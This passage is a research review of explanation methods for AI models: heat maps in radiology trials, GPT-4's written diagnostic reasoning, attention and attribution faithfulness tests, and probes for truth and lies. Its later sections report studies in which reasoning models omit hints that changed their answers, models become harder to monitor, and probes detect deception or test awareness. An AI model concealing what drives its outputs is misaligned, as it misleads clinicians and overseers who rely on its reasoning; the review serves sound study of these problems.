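Three radiologists made these explanations by hand. The boxes were therefore plausible by design but could not be faithful, since there was no model for them to reflect. This made the experiment a fairly pure test of how plausibility affects a reader. However, it had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether boxes are better than no explanation.

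A classifier that is often wrong is a harsher test of explanations. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, used one that had done well on its own test set but was right on only 12 of 21 examinations from a hospital in Australia. Answering "nothing wrong" every time would also have scored 12. They showed its Grad-CAM maps, and then its diagnoses, to 54 radiography students and 40 qualified radiographers, the professionals who take X-rays. The feedback improved accuracy overall, but not when the AI was wrong or when students looked at X-rays that showed an injury or disease. The participants' trust in the AI fell during the study. So people can come to trust a classifier less and still be unable to tell which of its answers to reject.

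### Reading the same scan twice

Some studies report much larger benefits. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (Nady, Salem and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists looked for cancer in 912 CT images, first without heat maps and then with Grad-CAM heat maps. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, equivalent to going from about 30 mistakes to one.

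The order of reading makes this result hard to interpret. Every radiologist read each scan first without a heat map, so the second reading also gave them another chance to catch their mistakes. Suppose a radiologist makes 30 mistakes on the first reading and would notice 20 of them just by looking again. Comparing the two readings would attribute all 20 corrections to the heat maps. Researchers could avoid this problem by having radiologists reread a random half of the scans without heat maps and the other half with them, then comparing the improvement in the two halves.

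A Grad-CAM map can also reveal the classifier's answer. Nady and colleagues' best classifiers were about 99% accurate on test images, so radiologists who inferred the answer from the map could have scored almost as well by copying it. The number of images may be misleading too, because neighbouring slices of one patient's lung are not independent cases. The full dataset has 30,020 images from 790 patients, an average of 38 each.

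Studies often have doctors read images first without AI and then with it, because this order is convenient and needs fewer doctors. In *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, six intensive-care physicians read each X-ray unaided and then immediately again with AI heat maps. This resembles how some hospitals would use the software, and researchers can see how often doctors change their minds, but not why.

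The neurosurgeons in Jin and colleagues' study also saw the heat maps last. Here the fixed order makes the lack of significant improvement more convincing, because an extra look at the cases should have favoured the heat maps.

### Fifty-one studies together

Ud Din and colleagues searched five databases up to November 2025 and found 51 studies in which people evaluated explanations of medical-image models. They rated only eight of the studies as having a low risk of bias, and the median number of evaluators was 10. For each outcome, the table shows the results of the studies that measured it explicitly.

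| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Clinical usefulness | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety when the model is wrong | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Clinicians usually like explanations and trust a model more when they have them. Very few studies checked whether explanations help when the model is wrong, and those that did found no consistent benefit. More trust helps only when the model is right, so the second row of the table isn't evidence that explanations work.

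The row for diagnostic decisions is probably too favourable. Ud Din and colleagues count the neurosurgeons' rise from 82.5% to 88.5% as a positive result for explanations. Most of that rise came from the prediction, and they acknowledge elsewhere in the review that the heat maps added nothing significant. In another of the eight better studies, 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer were less accurate with increasingly detailed explanations than with only the simplest AI output. In a mammography experiment that the reviewers discuss separately, heat maps did not reduce 92 radiologists' reliance on wrong suggestions across 2,760 decisions.

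The reviewers are more optimistic about explanations that use examples. Both of the positive safety results came from designs that make doctors compare alternatives. In one, the software presented evidence for and against a diagnosis, and in the other it showed similar past cases. Having to weigh two possibilities would plausibly discourage a doctor from accepting the first one. But the two studies had only 10 and 16 clinicians. The strongest study of example-based explanations had 118 participants, none of them medical experts. They understood and trusted counterfactual images more than heat maps, but that doesn't show whether radiologists would catch more errors with them.

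The review also describes the field as having no randomized trials, but it omits the one by Jabbour and colleagues, which had almost four times as many participants as the largest study in the review.

### The "false hope" argument

In 2021, Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* that doctors and regulators were placing false hope in current explanation methods. A highlighted region of an X-ray contains both useful and useless information, and the heat map doesn't show which the model used. The doctor has to guess, and will tend to assume the model relied on whatever the doctor would have relied on. The explanation is also an approximation with its own errors, so the doctor has to judge two uncertain outputs, the prediction and the explanation.

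Ghassemi and colleagues concluded that explanations can't justify trusting a model's answer about an individual patient. They would rather have hospitals rely on thorough validation, including tests on patients from other places. Similarly, doctors already prescribe some drugs because trials show that they are safe and effective, even though nobody fully understands how they work. Ghassemi and colleagues did think explanations could help developers find faults in a model.

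Validation can miss shortcuts that also work at new hospitals, and heat maps can suggest what to test, as they did for DeGrave and colleagues. This is a good reason for developers to keep using heat maps, but it doesn't rebut Ghassemi and colleagues, who had already accepted that use.

A reply about individual patients is harder to dismiss. Validation might show that a model is right 90% of the time, but the doctor still won't know whether today's patient is among the other 10%. Doctors therefore need some information about each case. The trials suggest that heat maps are poor at providing it, which supports Ghassemi and colleagues on heat maps, but it is less clear whether their argument covers all explanations. A sentence can name the finding and its location, which removes much of the ambiguity of a red patch, and a radiologist can check whether the finding is there.

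### Written explanations from GPT-4

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested written explanations on 101 US radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case had a short description and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists typed their diagnoses rather than choosing from a list. A control group of 24 had no AI advice. The others saw advice from GPT-4, a language model that can also process images, in one of three formats.

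| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| Five ranked diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| Step-by-step reasoning to one diagnosis | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |

Step-by-step reasoning was 7.2 points better than the diagnosis alone, with an interval from 0.3 to 14.2. Its length doesn't explain the result, since the lists of five diagnoses were slightly longer and helped least. The radiologists rated all three formats about equally helpful, so their ratings were again no guide to which one improved their diagnoses.

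But the groups didn't receive equally good advice. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step led it to diagnose one more case out of 20 correctly than the bare format did. If most radiologists adopted that diagnosis and would otherwise have got the case wrong, that case alone could add nearly five points to the group's accuracy. The reasoning might therefore have improved GPT-4's diagnoses more than it helped the radiologists judge them.

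Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the two effects. They first looked only at cases where the diagnosis and explanation were correct in all three formats or incorrect in all three. Radiologists shown step-by-step reasoning were right on 94.0% of these cases, compared with 95.8% for those shown five diagnoses, 89.6% for those shown only a diagnosis and 77.6% for those without AI. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant. Given the group sizes, these percentages fit a subset of only eight cases, so the analysis could easily have missed a real effect. As the researchers point out, it also excludes the cases where the format made the most difference.

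In their second analysis, the researchers kept all the cases and adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. The radiologists given step-by-step reasoning still did better, with about 1.7 times the odds of a correct answer compared with the diagnosis alone. But when the researchers adjusted for the radiologists' experience and skills, this advantage fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The reasoning itself may have helped, but I think 20 cases are too few to establish that.

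Spitzer and colleagues think that step-by-step reasoning worked by helping radiologists recognize GPT-4's errors. Their figures for how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4 offer only partial support:

| Format | Right diagnosis, right explanation | Right diagnosis, wrong explanation | Wrong diagnosis, right explanation | Wrong diagnosis, wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis | 90.1% | 81.2% | 25.0% | 30.6% |
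| Five diagnoses (first choice) | 87.7% | 75.0% | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8% | 94.0% | no cases | 30.4% |

Radiologists who read step-by-step reasoning followed wrong diagnoses 30.4% of the time, far less often than those who saw five diagnoses. But radiologists who saw one diagnosis with little or no explanation followed wrong diagnoses about as often (30.6%), which suggests that reading the reasoning didn't help radiologists catch errors.

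When GPT-4 reached the right diagnosis through a wrong explanation, 94.0% of the radiologists' answers still matched its diagnosis, slightly more than when the explanation was right. This helped accuracy in the experiment, but it suggests that the radiologists were judging the diagnosis and paying less attention to whether the reasoning behind it was sound. Small differences in the table mean little, because the wrong diagnoses fell on different cases in each format and only four of the 20 step-by-step diagnoses were wrong.

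Radiologists shown a list of five diagnoses did worst when the advice was wrong, although doctors are trained to consider several possibilities. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so radiologists stop thinking about diagnoses that aren't on it. This result complicates the idea that comparing alternatives protects doctors from automation bias. The protection may depend on whether the software gives evidence against each option or only lists more options.

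The experiment, run in late 2025, used a version of GPT-4 from February 2024, which is far behind current models. A more accurate model would make fewer mistakes for radiologists to catch, and radiologists might get out of the habit of looking for them.

In a 2025 trial, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested how deliberately wrong advice affected 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a course on using AI. The physicians could consult advice from ChatGPT on six written cases. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three of the cases. Despite their training, these physicians scored about 73% on average, compared with about 85% for those whose advice had no inserted errors. Both groups received written advice, so the trial doesn't show whether explanations made the errors more or less convincing.

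### Whether written reasoning is faithful

None of these trials tested whether the text reflected how the model reached its answer. An unfaithful explanation can still be useful. If GPT-4 mentions a blocked artery, a radiologist can look for the blockage and reject the diagnosis if it isn't there, whatever led GPT-4 to suggest it. Spitzer and colleagues note research showing that language models' explanations can be unfaithful, which makes them of little help in verifying a model's reasoning.

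Step-by-step reasoning is more likely to be faithful than an explanation written afterwards, because the model writes the reasoning first and can use it to produce the answer. GPT-4's improved accuracy is consistent with this, although one extra case in 20 is weak evidence. Even if the reasoning contributes to the answer, it can leave out something that mattered more.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested for such omissions in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave two models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. One hint was a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. Another was hidden in data attached to the question. If a model chose a different answer without the hint and switched to the hinted answer when it was there, the hint had very probably caused the change.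 The researchers then checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \Pr\big[\text{reasoning mentions the hint} \;\big|\; \text{the hint changed the answer}\big]$$

If a hint changes 40 answers and the reasoning mentions it in 10 of those cases, the score is 25%. The researchers corrected for answers that would have changed by chance. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 25% and DeepSeek R1 scored 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was usually longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so the models weren't omitting it to save space.

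A hint planted in a prompt is a shortcut, like a hospital tag planted on an X-ray, and in both cases researchers know what changed the answer. But a model can use a simple hint without working anything out, so it doesn't need to write the hint down. Reasoning may be more faithful on problems that a model can't solve without writing out intermediate steps, but that safeguard may be weakening. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

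A written explanation could mislead a radiologist by omitting a cue that influenced the model, even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose a referral note says "probable heart failure", and this remark sways a language model towards that diagnosis. Its written reasoning mentions only an enlarged heart and fluid in the lungs, both visible on the X-ray. The radiologist confirms both findings and takes the model's answer as an independent second opinion, when the model has largely repeated the referring doctor's. The radiologist could not tell this from the explanation, but running the model again without the remark might reveal it.

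## Attention weights and word-level attributions in language models

The simplest way to find out whether a remark in a prompt affected a language model's output is to remove it and run the model again. Doing this for every word of a long prompt is slow, so researchers use attention weights or token attributions to score all the words at once, as a heat map does for pixels.

### The attention dispute

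By 2019 many papers presented attention weights as a view into a model's reasoning. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether the words with the largest weights were really responsible for the output. Most of their models used an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word, here in both directions. It produces a list of numbers $h_t$ at each word, and an attention layer gives each word a weight $\alpha_t$, with the weights adding up to 1. For a classifier with two labels, the prediction is

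$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big)$$

where $\theta$ is a list of learned weights and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability.

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, it should agree with other measures of importance. They compared attention weights with gradients using Kendall's $\tau$, another measure of rank correlation. The average correlation was between 0.35 and 0.47 on six of the seven classification datasets and about 0.1 on the seventh, a set of newsgroup posts. When they replaced the LSTM with a simple network that encodes each word separately, the averages rose to between 0.65 and 0.81.

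Jain and Wallace also reasoned that different attention weights should give a different prediction. One classifier put most of its attention on "waste" in a negative film review and gave a 0.01 probability that the review was positive. They found another set of weights, concentrated on "was", that gave the same probability. They then searched whole datasets for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01. The difference was often close to the maximum possible. The main exception was hospital notes that the model classified as diabetic. A few words probably provided most of the evidence in those notes, so moving attention away from them changed the prediction.

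A three-word example shows how different attention weights can give the same prediction. If the text is "what a waste" and the values of $\theta \cdot h_t$ are −4, −5 and −5, attention weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 give a total of −4.9, and so do weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. Both produce a probability of 0.007, although one heat map highlights "waste" and the other highlights "a". The position of "a" can hold strong negative evidence because the LSTM mixes in information from neighbouring words, so a large weight on a position is not the same as a large weight on the word there.

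Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the comparison with gradients but objected to the alternative attention weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen these weights separately for each text without changing the rest of the model, so they had not shown that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

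"Attention is not not Explanation" first tested whether the models needed attention at all. When every word was weighted equally, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on one set of news articles, but from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes notes. The paper dropped both of its news datasets, since attention can't explain much in a model that does almost as well without it.

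Next they trained a complete second model to imitate the first one's predictions with different attention. For each text, it minimized

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

where $a$ is the new model and $b$ the original. The first term measures the difference between their predictions, the second measures the difference between their attention weights, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. This is harder than Jain and Wallace's search because one set of parameters has to work for every text. It still succeeded. On film reviews, the new model scored 0.906, about the same as the original, with an average attention difference of 0.405 on a scale that ends at 0.69. The differences were smaller than those Jain and Wallace had found one text at a time.

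Wiegreffe and Pinter then tested whether the weights contained useful information about the task by passing them to a simpler network that processes each word separately.

| Weights given to the simpler network | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| From the original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the imitating model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

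The original weights helped on every dataset, and the imitator's weights usually did much worse, so trained attention isn't arbitrary. But this test shows only that the weights pick out words useful for the task, not that the original model used those words.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one, and that their own results should worry anyone who treats attention as the one faithful account. Later work didn't settle the matter. Chaszczewicz describes a 2019 study by Sofia Serrano and Noah Smith in which removing words with high gradient scores changed decisions more easily than removing those with high attention. Shikhar Vashishth and colleagues replied that attention explains more on other kinds of task. *Attention Meets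 Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that both original positions rested mainly on experiments. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, argue that the formal case against attention is wrong and that one can isolate the part of the weights that affects the output.

Using gradients as the standard of comparison was a weakness, as Jain and Wallace acknowledged. If two attribution methods disagree, either could be wrong. Chaszczewicz cites later work that found little correlation among a range of attribution methods.

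### Planted words

Planting a shortcut in the training data gives researchers a better standard for judging attributions, in text as in X-rays. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) inserted invented words into film reviews and Wikipedia comments. In the simplest version, one word determined the label. In another, the word determined the label only if a second invented word was also present. In a third, the order of two words determined the label. The altered examples made each training set 20% larger.

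The researchers then checked that the classifiers had learned the rule. On test texts where only the planted words predicted the label, every classifier trained on data with the planted words scored at least 99.7%, while those trained on the original data scored 50%. The planted words had to be the most important, so a faithful attribution should rank them at the top.

The table shows the share of planted words that each method ranked first (or in the top two, when the rule used two words). BERT is a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. LIME hides random sets of words and fits a linear model to the model's resulting predictions. Integrated Gradients here uses a placeholder word as its baseline.

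| Classifier and method | One word, short reviews | Word in context, short reviews | Word in context, long reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, size of gradient | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| BERT, gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| BERT, Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| BERT, LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| LSTM, size of gradient | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| LSTM, gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.35 |
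| LSTM, Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| LSTM, LIME | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.66 |

The size of the gradient was the best method for BERT and the worst for the LSTM on short reviews. Gradient times input found the single word perfectly in the LSTM but mostly missed it in BERT. Even with the LSTM, its score dropped from 1.00 to 0.35 when the rule involved two words and the reviews were long. Testing it only on single words would therefore have made it seem more reliable than it was.

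Small choices inside a method mattered as much as the choice of method. A word's gradient is a list of numbers that researchers must reduce to one score. The gradient (3, −3), for example, has a length of 4.2 but an average of 0, because the two numbers cancel. For BERT and a single planted word, using the length gave a precision of 0.99, and using the average gave about 0.4. For Integrated Gradients, changing the baseline from the placeholder to padding (the filler that makes texts equally long) lowered precision on the ordered pair in short reviews from 0.71 to 0.14.

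These results come from one training run per classifier, and the planted words are cruder than most real cues. But classifiers do learn similar cues. Bastings and colleagues cite earlier findings that BERT largely ignores the rest of a film review if it contains a rating such as "7 / 10".

### What some attributions cannot reveal

A better method may not fix failures like these. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that for some questions a family of methods can do no better than guessing. The family includes Integrated Gradients and SHAP, which is based on Shapley values.

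The theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the change in output between the baseline and the input. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. Together, these properties mean that a feature's score in such a model depends only on its function's values at the baseline and at the input.

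Take a model with one feature, a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, and consider three possible functions:

| Function | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Attribution | Output at 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2.1 |
| Rises to 3 at 1, then falls | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.9 |
| Rises to 2 at 1, then stays flat | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

All three get an attribution of 2. A user who sees only that number can't tell whether raising the feature would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for almost any behaviour near the input, one can build a model with that behaviour and any chosen attribution.

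Formally, suppose a user applies some rule to the attribution to decide whether the model has a certain behaviour, such as reacting to a watermark on an X-ray. Sensitivity is how often the rule detects the behaviour when it is there, and specificity is how often it correctly reports that it isn't, each for the worst model. The theorem is

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A biased coin that comes up "yes" 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3, which already reaches the limit.

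The worst case may be rare in practice, so the researchers also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. Integrated Gradients and SHAP were close to guessing in almost all experiments. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did better on some tabular datasets, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. The image test was harsh because it treated single pixels as features.

The result is narrower than Sarpong and Commey suggest when they summarize it as proof that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements. The gradients of the three functions at 2 are 1, −1 and 0, so a plain gradient correctly shows how each function responds to very small changes. If the model is linear, all the usual methods work. For larger changes, a user can skip attribution and run the model on altered inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues give a formula for how many random trials this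 takes. If the model's output can't change faster than its input, five trials give a 92% chance of detecting whether changing one feature by up to 0.05 can move the output by 0.01. For ten features changed together, it takes roughly 20,000 trials.

Applying the theorem to text needs some care because it concerns features that vary continuously, like the brightness of a pixel. The researchers expect it to extend to features with more than a few possible values, but a word that is either present or deleted has only two. One can test the effect of deleting a single word directly. Testing combinations of deletions is harder because there are so many of them. 20 sentences, each kept or deleted, allow more than a million.

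### Deletion tests on current models

Deletion is also the usual way to test attributions on large models. Removing the highest-ranked tokens should disrupt the answer, and keeping only those tokens should preserve it. In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) ran both tests on Llama-3.1-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, by replacing tokens with zeros. The table shows the combined score from the two tests, where higher is better.

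| Method | Factual recall | Questions about a passage | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Plain gradient | 10.80 | −3.27 | 0.06 |
| Integrated Gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Average attention | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| The researchers' own method | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

Plain gradients did worse than random scores on two of the three tasks, and attention beat gradients on all three. This is surprising because gradients were the standard that attention failed to meet in 2019. The result doesn't prove Jain and Wallace wrong, because they used LSTMs and a different test. Attention may also do particularly well when a model answers from a passage, if the model does so largely by copying.

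However, this test has the same weakness as altering pixels in an image, because zeros are not words. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) measured how much the result depends on how the text is altered. They kept the 20% of tokens that a method ranked highest, either deleted the rest or replaced them with words from other texts, and compared the result with those from 50 random selections of the same size. In their example, attention ranks "gorgeous" and "seductive" highest in "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie". These words preserve the prediction better than 92% of the random selections when the other words are deleted, and better than 68% when they are replaced.

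On seven models with up to eight billion parameters, the deletion and replacement versions of the test sometimes led to opposite conclusions. When Llama-3.2 had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, attention beat random tokens 86.4% of the time with deletion but only 42.6% with replacement. For Qwen on the same task, the rates were 77.3% and 77.5%, which is much better evidence that attention had found the important words.

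In the deletion test, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and method did worse than random tokens. Of these, 14 used gradients, which often favoured words like "a" at the start of a sentence. Nine of the 18 still beat random tokens in more than 45% of comparisons, so they are better described as useless than as misleading. A related experiment on steps of written reasoning shows why the random baseline is still essential. Removing the steps that mattered most to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's answers on a sentiment task gave an impressive score of 0.86 out of 1, but those steps beat random ones only 20% of the time, because removing almost anything damaged the output.

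Basu and Chakraborty also compared the attributions with words that people had marked as reasons for the label. They detected no correlation between agreement with people and success on the deletion test, though with about 400 examples per model they could have missed a weak one. As with radiologists' outlines, agreement with people is poor evidence that an attribution shows the model's reasons.

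Gentler forms of deletion can introduce their own bias. One popular version treats each word's attribution score as the probability of keeping that word. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) point out that a method with generally higher scores then keeps more of the text and looks better for that reason alone. They correct for this by raising every score to a power chosen so that all methods keep the same expected share of words. For example, taking the square roots of 0.64 and 0.36 gives 0.8 and 0.6, which raises the expected share from 50% to 70%. After this correction, no method was consistently best at finding words that were enough to preserve the output.

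### Long answers and interacting words

A classifier gives one answer, but a chatbot may write hundreds of tokens, each with its own attribution. Researchers often combine these attributions by measuring how much deleting part of the input lowers the log probability of the whole response. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) lists this among the standard tests.

The total change in log probability across a response can hide the effect a reader cares about. Suppose a response is 50 tokens long and includes a drug dose. Deleting the sentence in the prompt that gives the dose lowers the probability of that one number from 0.9 to 0.1, a drop of 2.2 in log probability. Deleting an instruction about style lowers the probability of every token from 0.9 to 0.85, which adds up to a drop of 2.9. The style instruction would rank higher, although the sentence giving the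 dose affects that number much more.

Models also learn information in training that isn't in the prompt. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) removes sentences and measures how far newly generated text departs from the original. Models can still write plausible text from that information, which limits how much removing a sentence can change the output. A sentence that the model used may therefore get a low score because the model could have written similar text without it.

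Words and sentences also interact. *SelfCite* (2025) describes ContextCite, a method that deletes random sets of sentences and fits a linear model to the log odds of the original response. Suppose a response has a probability of 0.95 if either of two sentences is present and 0.05 if both are missing. Deleting one sentence at a time doesn't change the probability, so both would seem irrelevant. A linear fit to all four combinations does better, giving each sentence a weight of about 2.9. But the fit would give the same weights if the model needed both sentences, so a user couldn't tell from them whether one sentence was enough.

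*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that when features are correlated, separate scores for each feature can't represent some very simple functions. It recommends scoring groups of features together. That helps if the groups are right, but in a long document the related sentences may be pages apart.

Written reasoning adds another complication, because the model reads its own earlier tokens. *Tracing the Evidence* deletes parts of an image or question but keeps the generated reasoning fixed, because the researchers want to explain that reasoning. But if the model has already written that the left lung is cloudy, it may be able to finish its answer without the X-ray, and the score for the last few words would then understate how much the image mattered.

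### Failures not yet shown in text

Many of the failures of heat maps also occur in text, including missed shortcuts and scores that do worse than chance. The best-known failure, a map that stays the same when the network's weights are random, is still mostly assumed rather than demonstrated in large language models. Basu and Chakraborty, Jantsch and colleagues, and Huang and Chan compare attributions with random scores. Those comparisons show whether a ranking beats chance, but not whether it depends on what the model learned. Gradient times input could plausibly fail in text as it did in images if some words have much larger input vectors than others and dominate the map whatever the network's weights are.

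A little evidence, all from older models, shows how retraining affects attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight versions of their LSTM classifiers from different random starting points. Attention was surprisingly stable on short film reviews but varied a good deal on clinical notes on patients without diabetes.

Another gap in the evidence is how often attribution methods give false alarms. In medical imaging, heat maps highlighted hospital tags even when the classifier didn't use them, and word-level attributions might highlight an unusual word in the same way. Bastings and colleagues measured precision on classifiers that had learned the planted rule. They also trained classifiers without the rule. Computing attributions for those classifiers on the same altered texts would show how often a method highlights a word that the model doesn't use.

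## Probes that detect truth, lies and other concepts

Even a perfect attribution would show only which words affected an answer. Someone worried about deception wants to know whether the model has information against what it is stating, and no single word shows that. Researchers look for such properties by training probes on the model's activations.

### Training and scoring a probe

To build a probe for true statements, researchers collect statements labelled true or false, run the language model on each one, and record the activations $h$ at one layer. A linear probe turns this list of numbers into a probability:

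$$p(h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts only the probe's weights $w$ and constant $b$, so that $p$ is high for true statements and low for false ones. The researchers then test the probe on new statements.

A response has many tokens, and each has its own activations $h_j$. The simplest probe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which covers monitoring of Google's models, averages over all $n$ of them:

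$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot h_j$$

If $w = (2, -1)$ and the three tokens in a response have activations $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(2,1)$, the tokens score 2, −1 and 3, and the response scores their mean, 1.33. This takes so little computation that a company could run a probe on every response.

Researchers usually report a probe's accuracy or its AUC. For a lie detector, AUC is how often the probe rates a random honest answer as more honest than a random lie. An AUC near 0.5 is no better than guessing, and one near 0 means the probe separates the two kinds of answer well but rates the lies as more honest.

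### What the probe learned by itself

A probe is also a trained model, so it may have learned the task from its own training labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They studied probes that predict a word's part of speech, choosing from 45 tags, from the activations of ELMo, an older language model. For comparison, they made a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag. "Cat" might always count as a verb, for instance. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so a probe that predicts them must have memorized which word goes with which tag. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

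$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

One hypothetical probe predicts 95% of the real tags and 90% of the random ones correctly, so its selectivity is 5 points. Another predicts 93% and 60%, for a selectivity of 33 points. The first is more accurate on the real tags, but it could have memorized most of its answers, so the second is better evidence that the activations contain information about parts of speech.

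Hewitt and Liang's real probes showed the same pattern:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger neural network gained 0.1 points on the real task and over 21 on the random one. Selectivity also changed which layer looked better. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The probe may have been more accurate on the first layer only because individual words were easier to recognize there.

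*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes control tasks because their random tags don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in the control task it is always one or the other, so memorization is the best strategy. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case where selectivity was misleading. Its method, which uses a prompt instead of a separate classifier, scored 74.5% on random tags. That made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had indicated the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly one can encode the labels given the activations, which penalizes a probe that has to memorize.

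Comparing a probe with one trained on random labels also doesn't show how much of its accuracy comes from the words alone. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) reports a probe that identified which of ten emotions a text described with 63.6% accuracy. Training on shuffled labels gave 10.6%, while a classifier that only counted words, with no access to the language model, reached 54.6%. The activations therefore added nine points to what the words alone provided, rather than the 53 points suggested by the shuffled labels. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to check whether a model has seen benchmark questions in training, requires comparisons with both random labels and the best classifier one can build from surface differences in the text.

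Some researchers compare a trained probe with random directions in the activations. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), trained directions distinguished test prompts from ordinary use with an AUC of 0.7 or more, compared with about 0.5 for random ones. Training clearly helped, but a direction that responded only to the prompts' format or topic would also have beaten random ones, because the test prompts came from an honesty benchmark and the ordinary ones from a collection of real chats.

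Random directions can separate lies from honest answers surprisingly well when the two use different words. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) studied a dataset in which 125 of 139 lies, but only 135 of 2,000 honest answers, were denials of knowledge such as "I do not know the answer". One random direction in 40 had an AUC of at least 0.926. A probe for lies could therefore score an impressive-sounding 0.9 on this dataset without beating chance.

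### Probing a random network

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analyses linked parts of its brain to the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had run many statistical tests without correcting for how many they ran. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025, revised 2026) applies the same idea to language models.

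Researchers gave 300 sentences from film reviews to an untrained copy of BERT with random weights. They averaged its activations over each sentence and trained a probe on these averages to predict whether the review was positive. The probe still did better than chance on sentences it hadn't seen.

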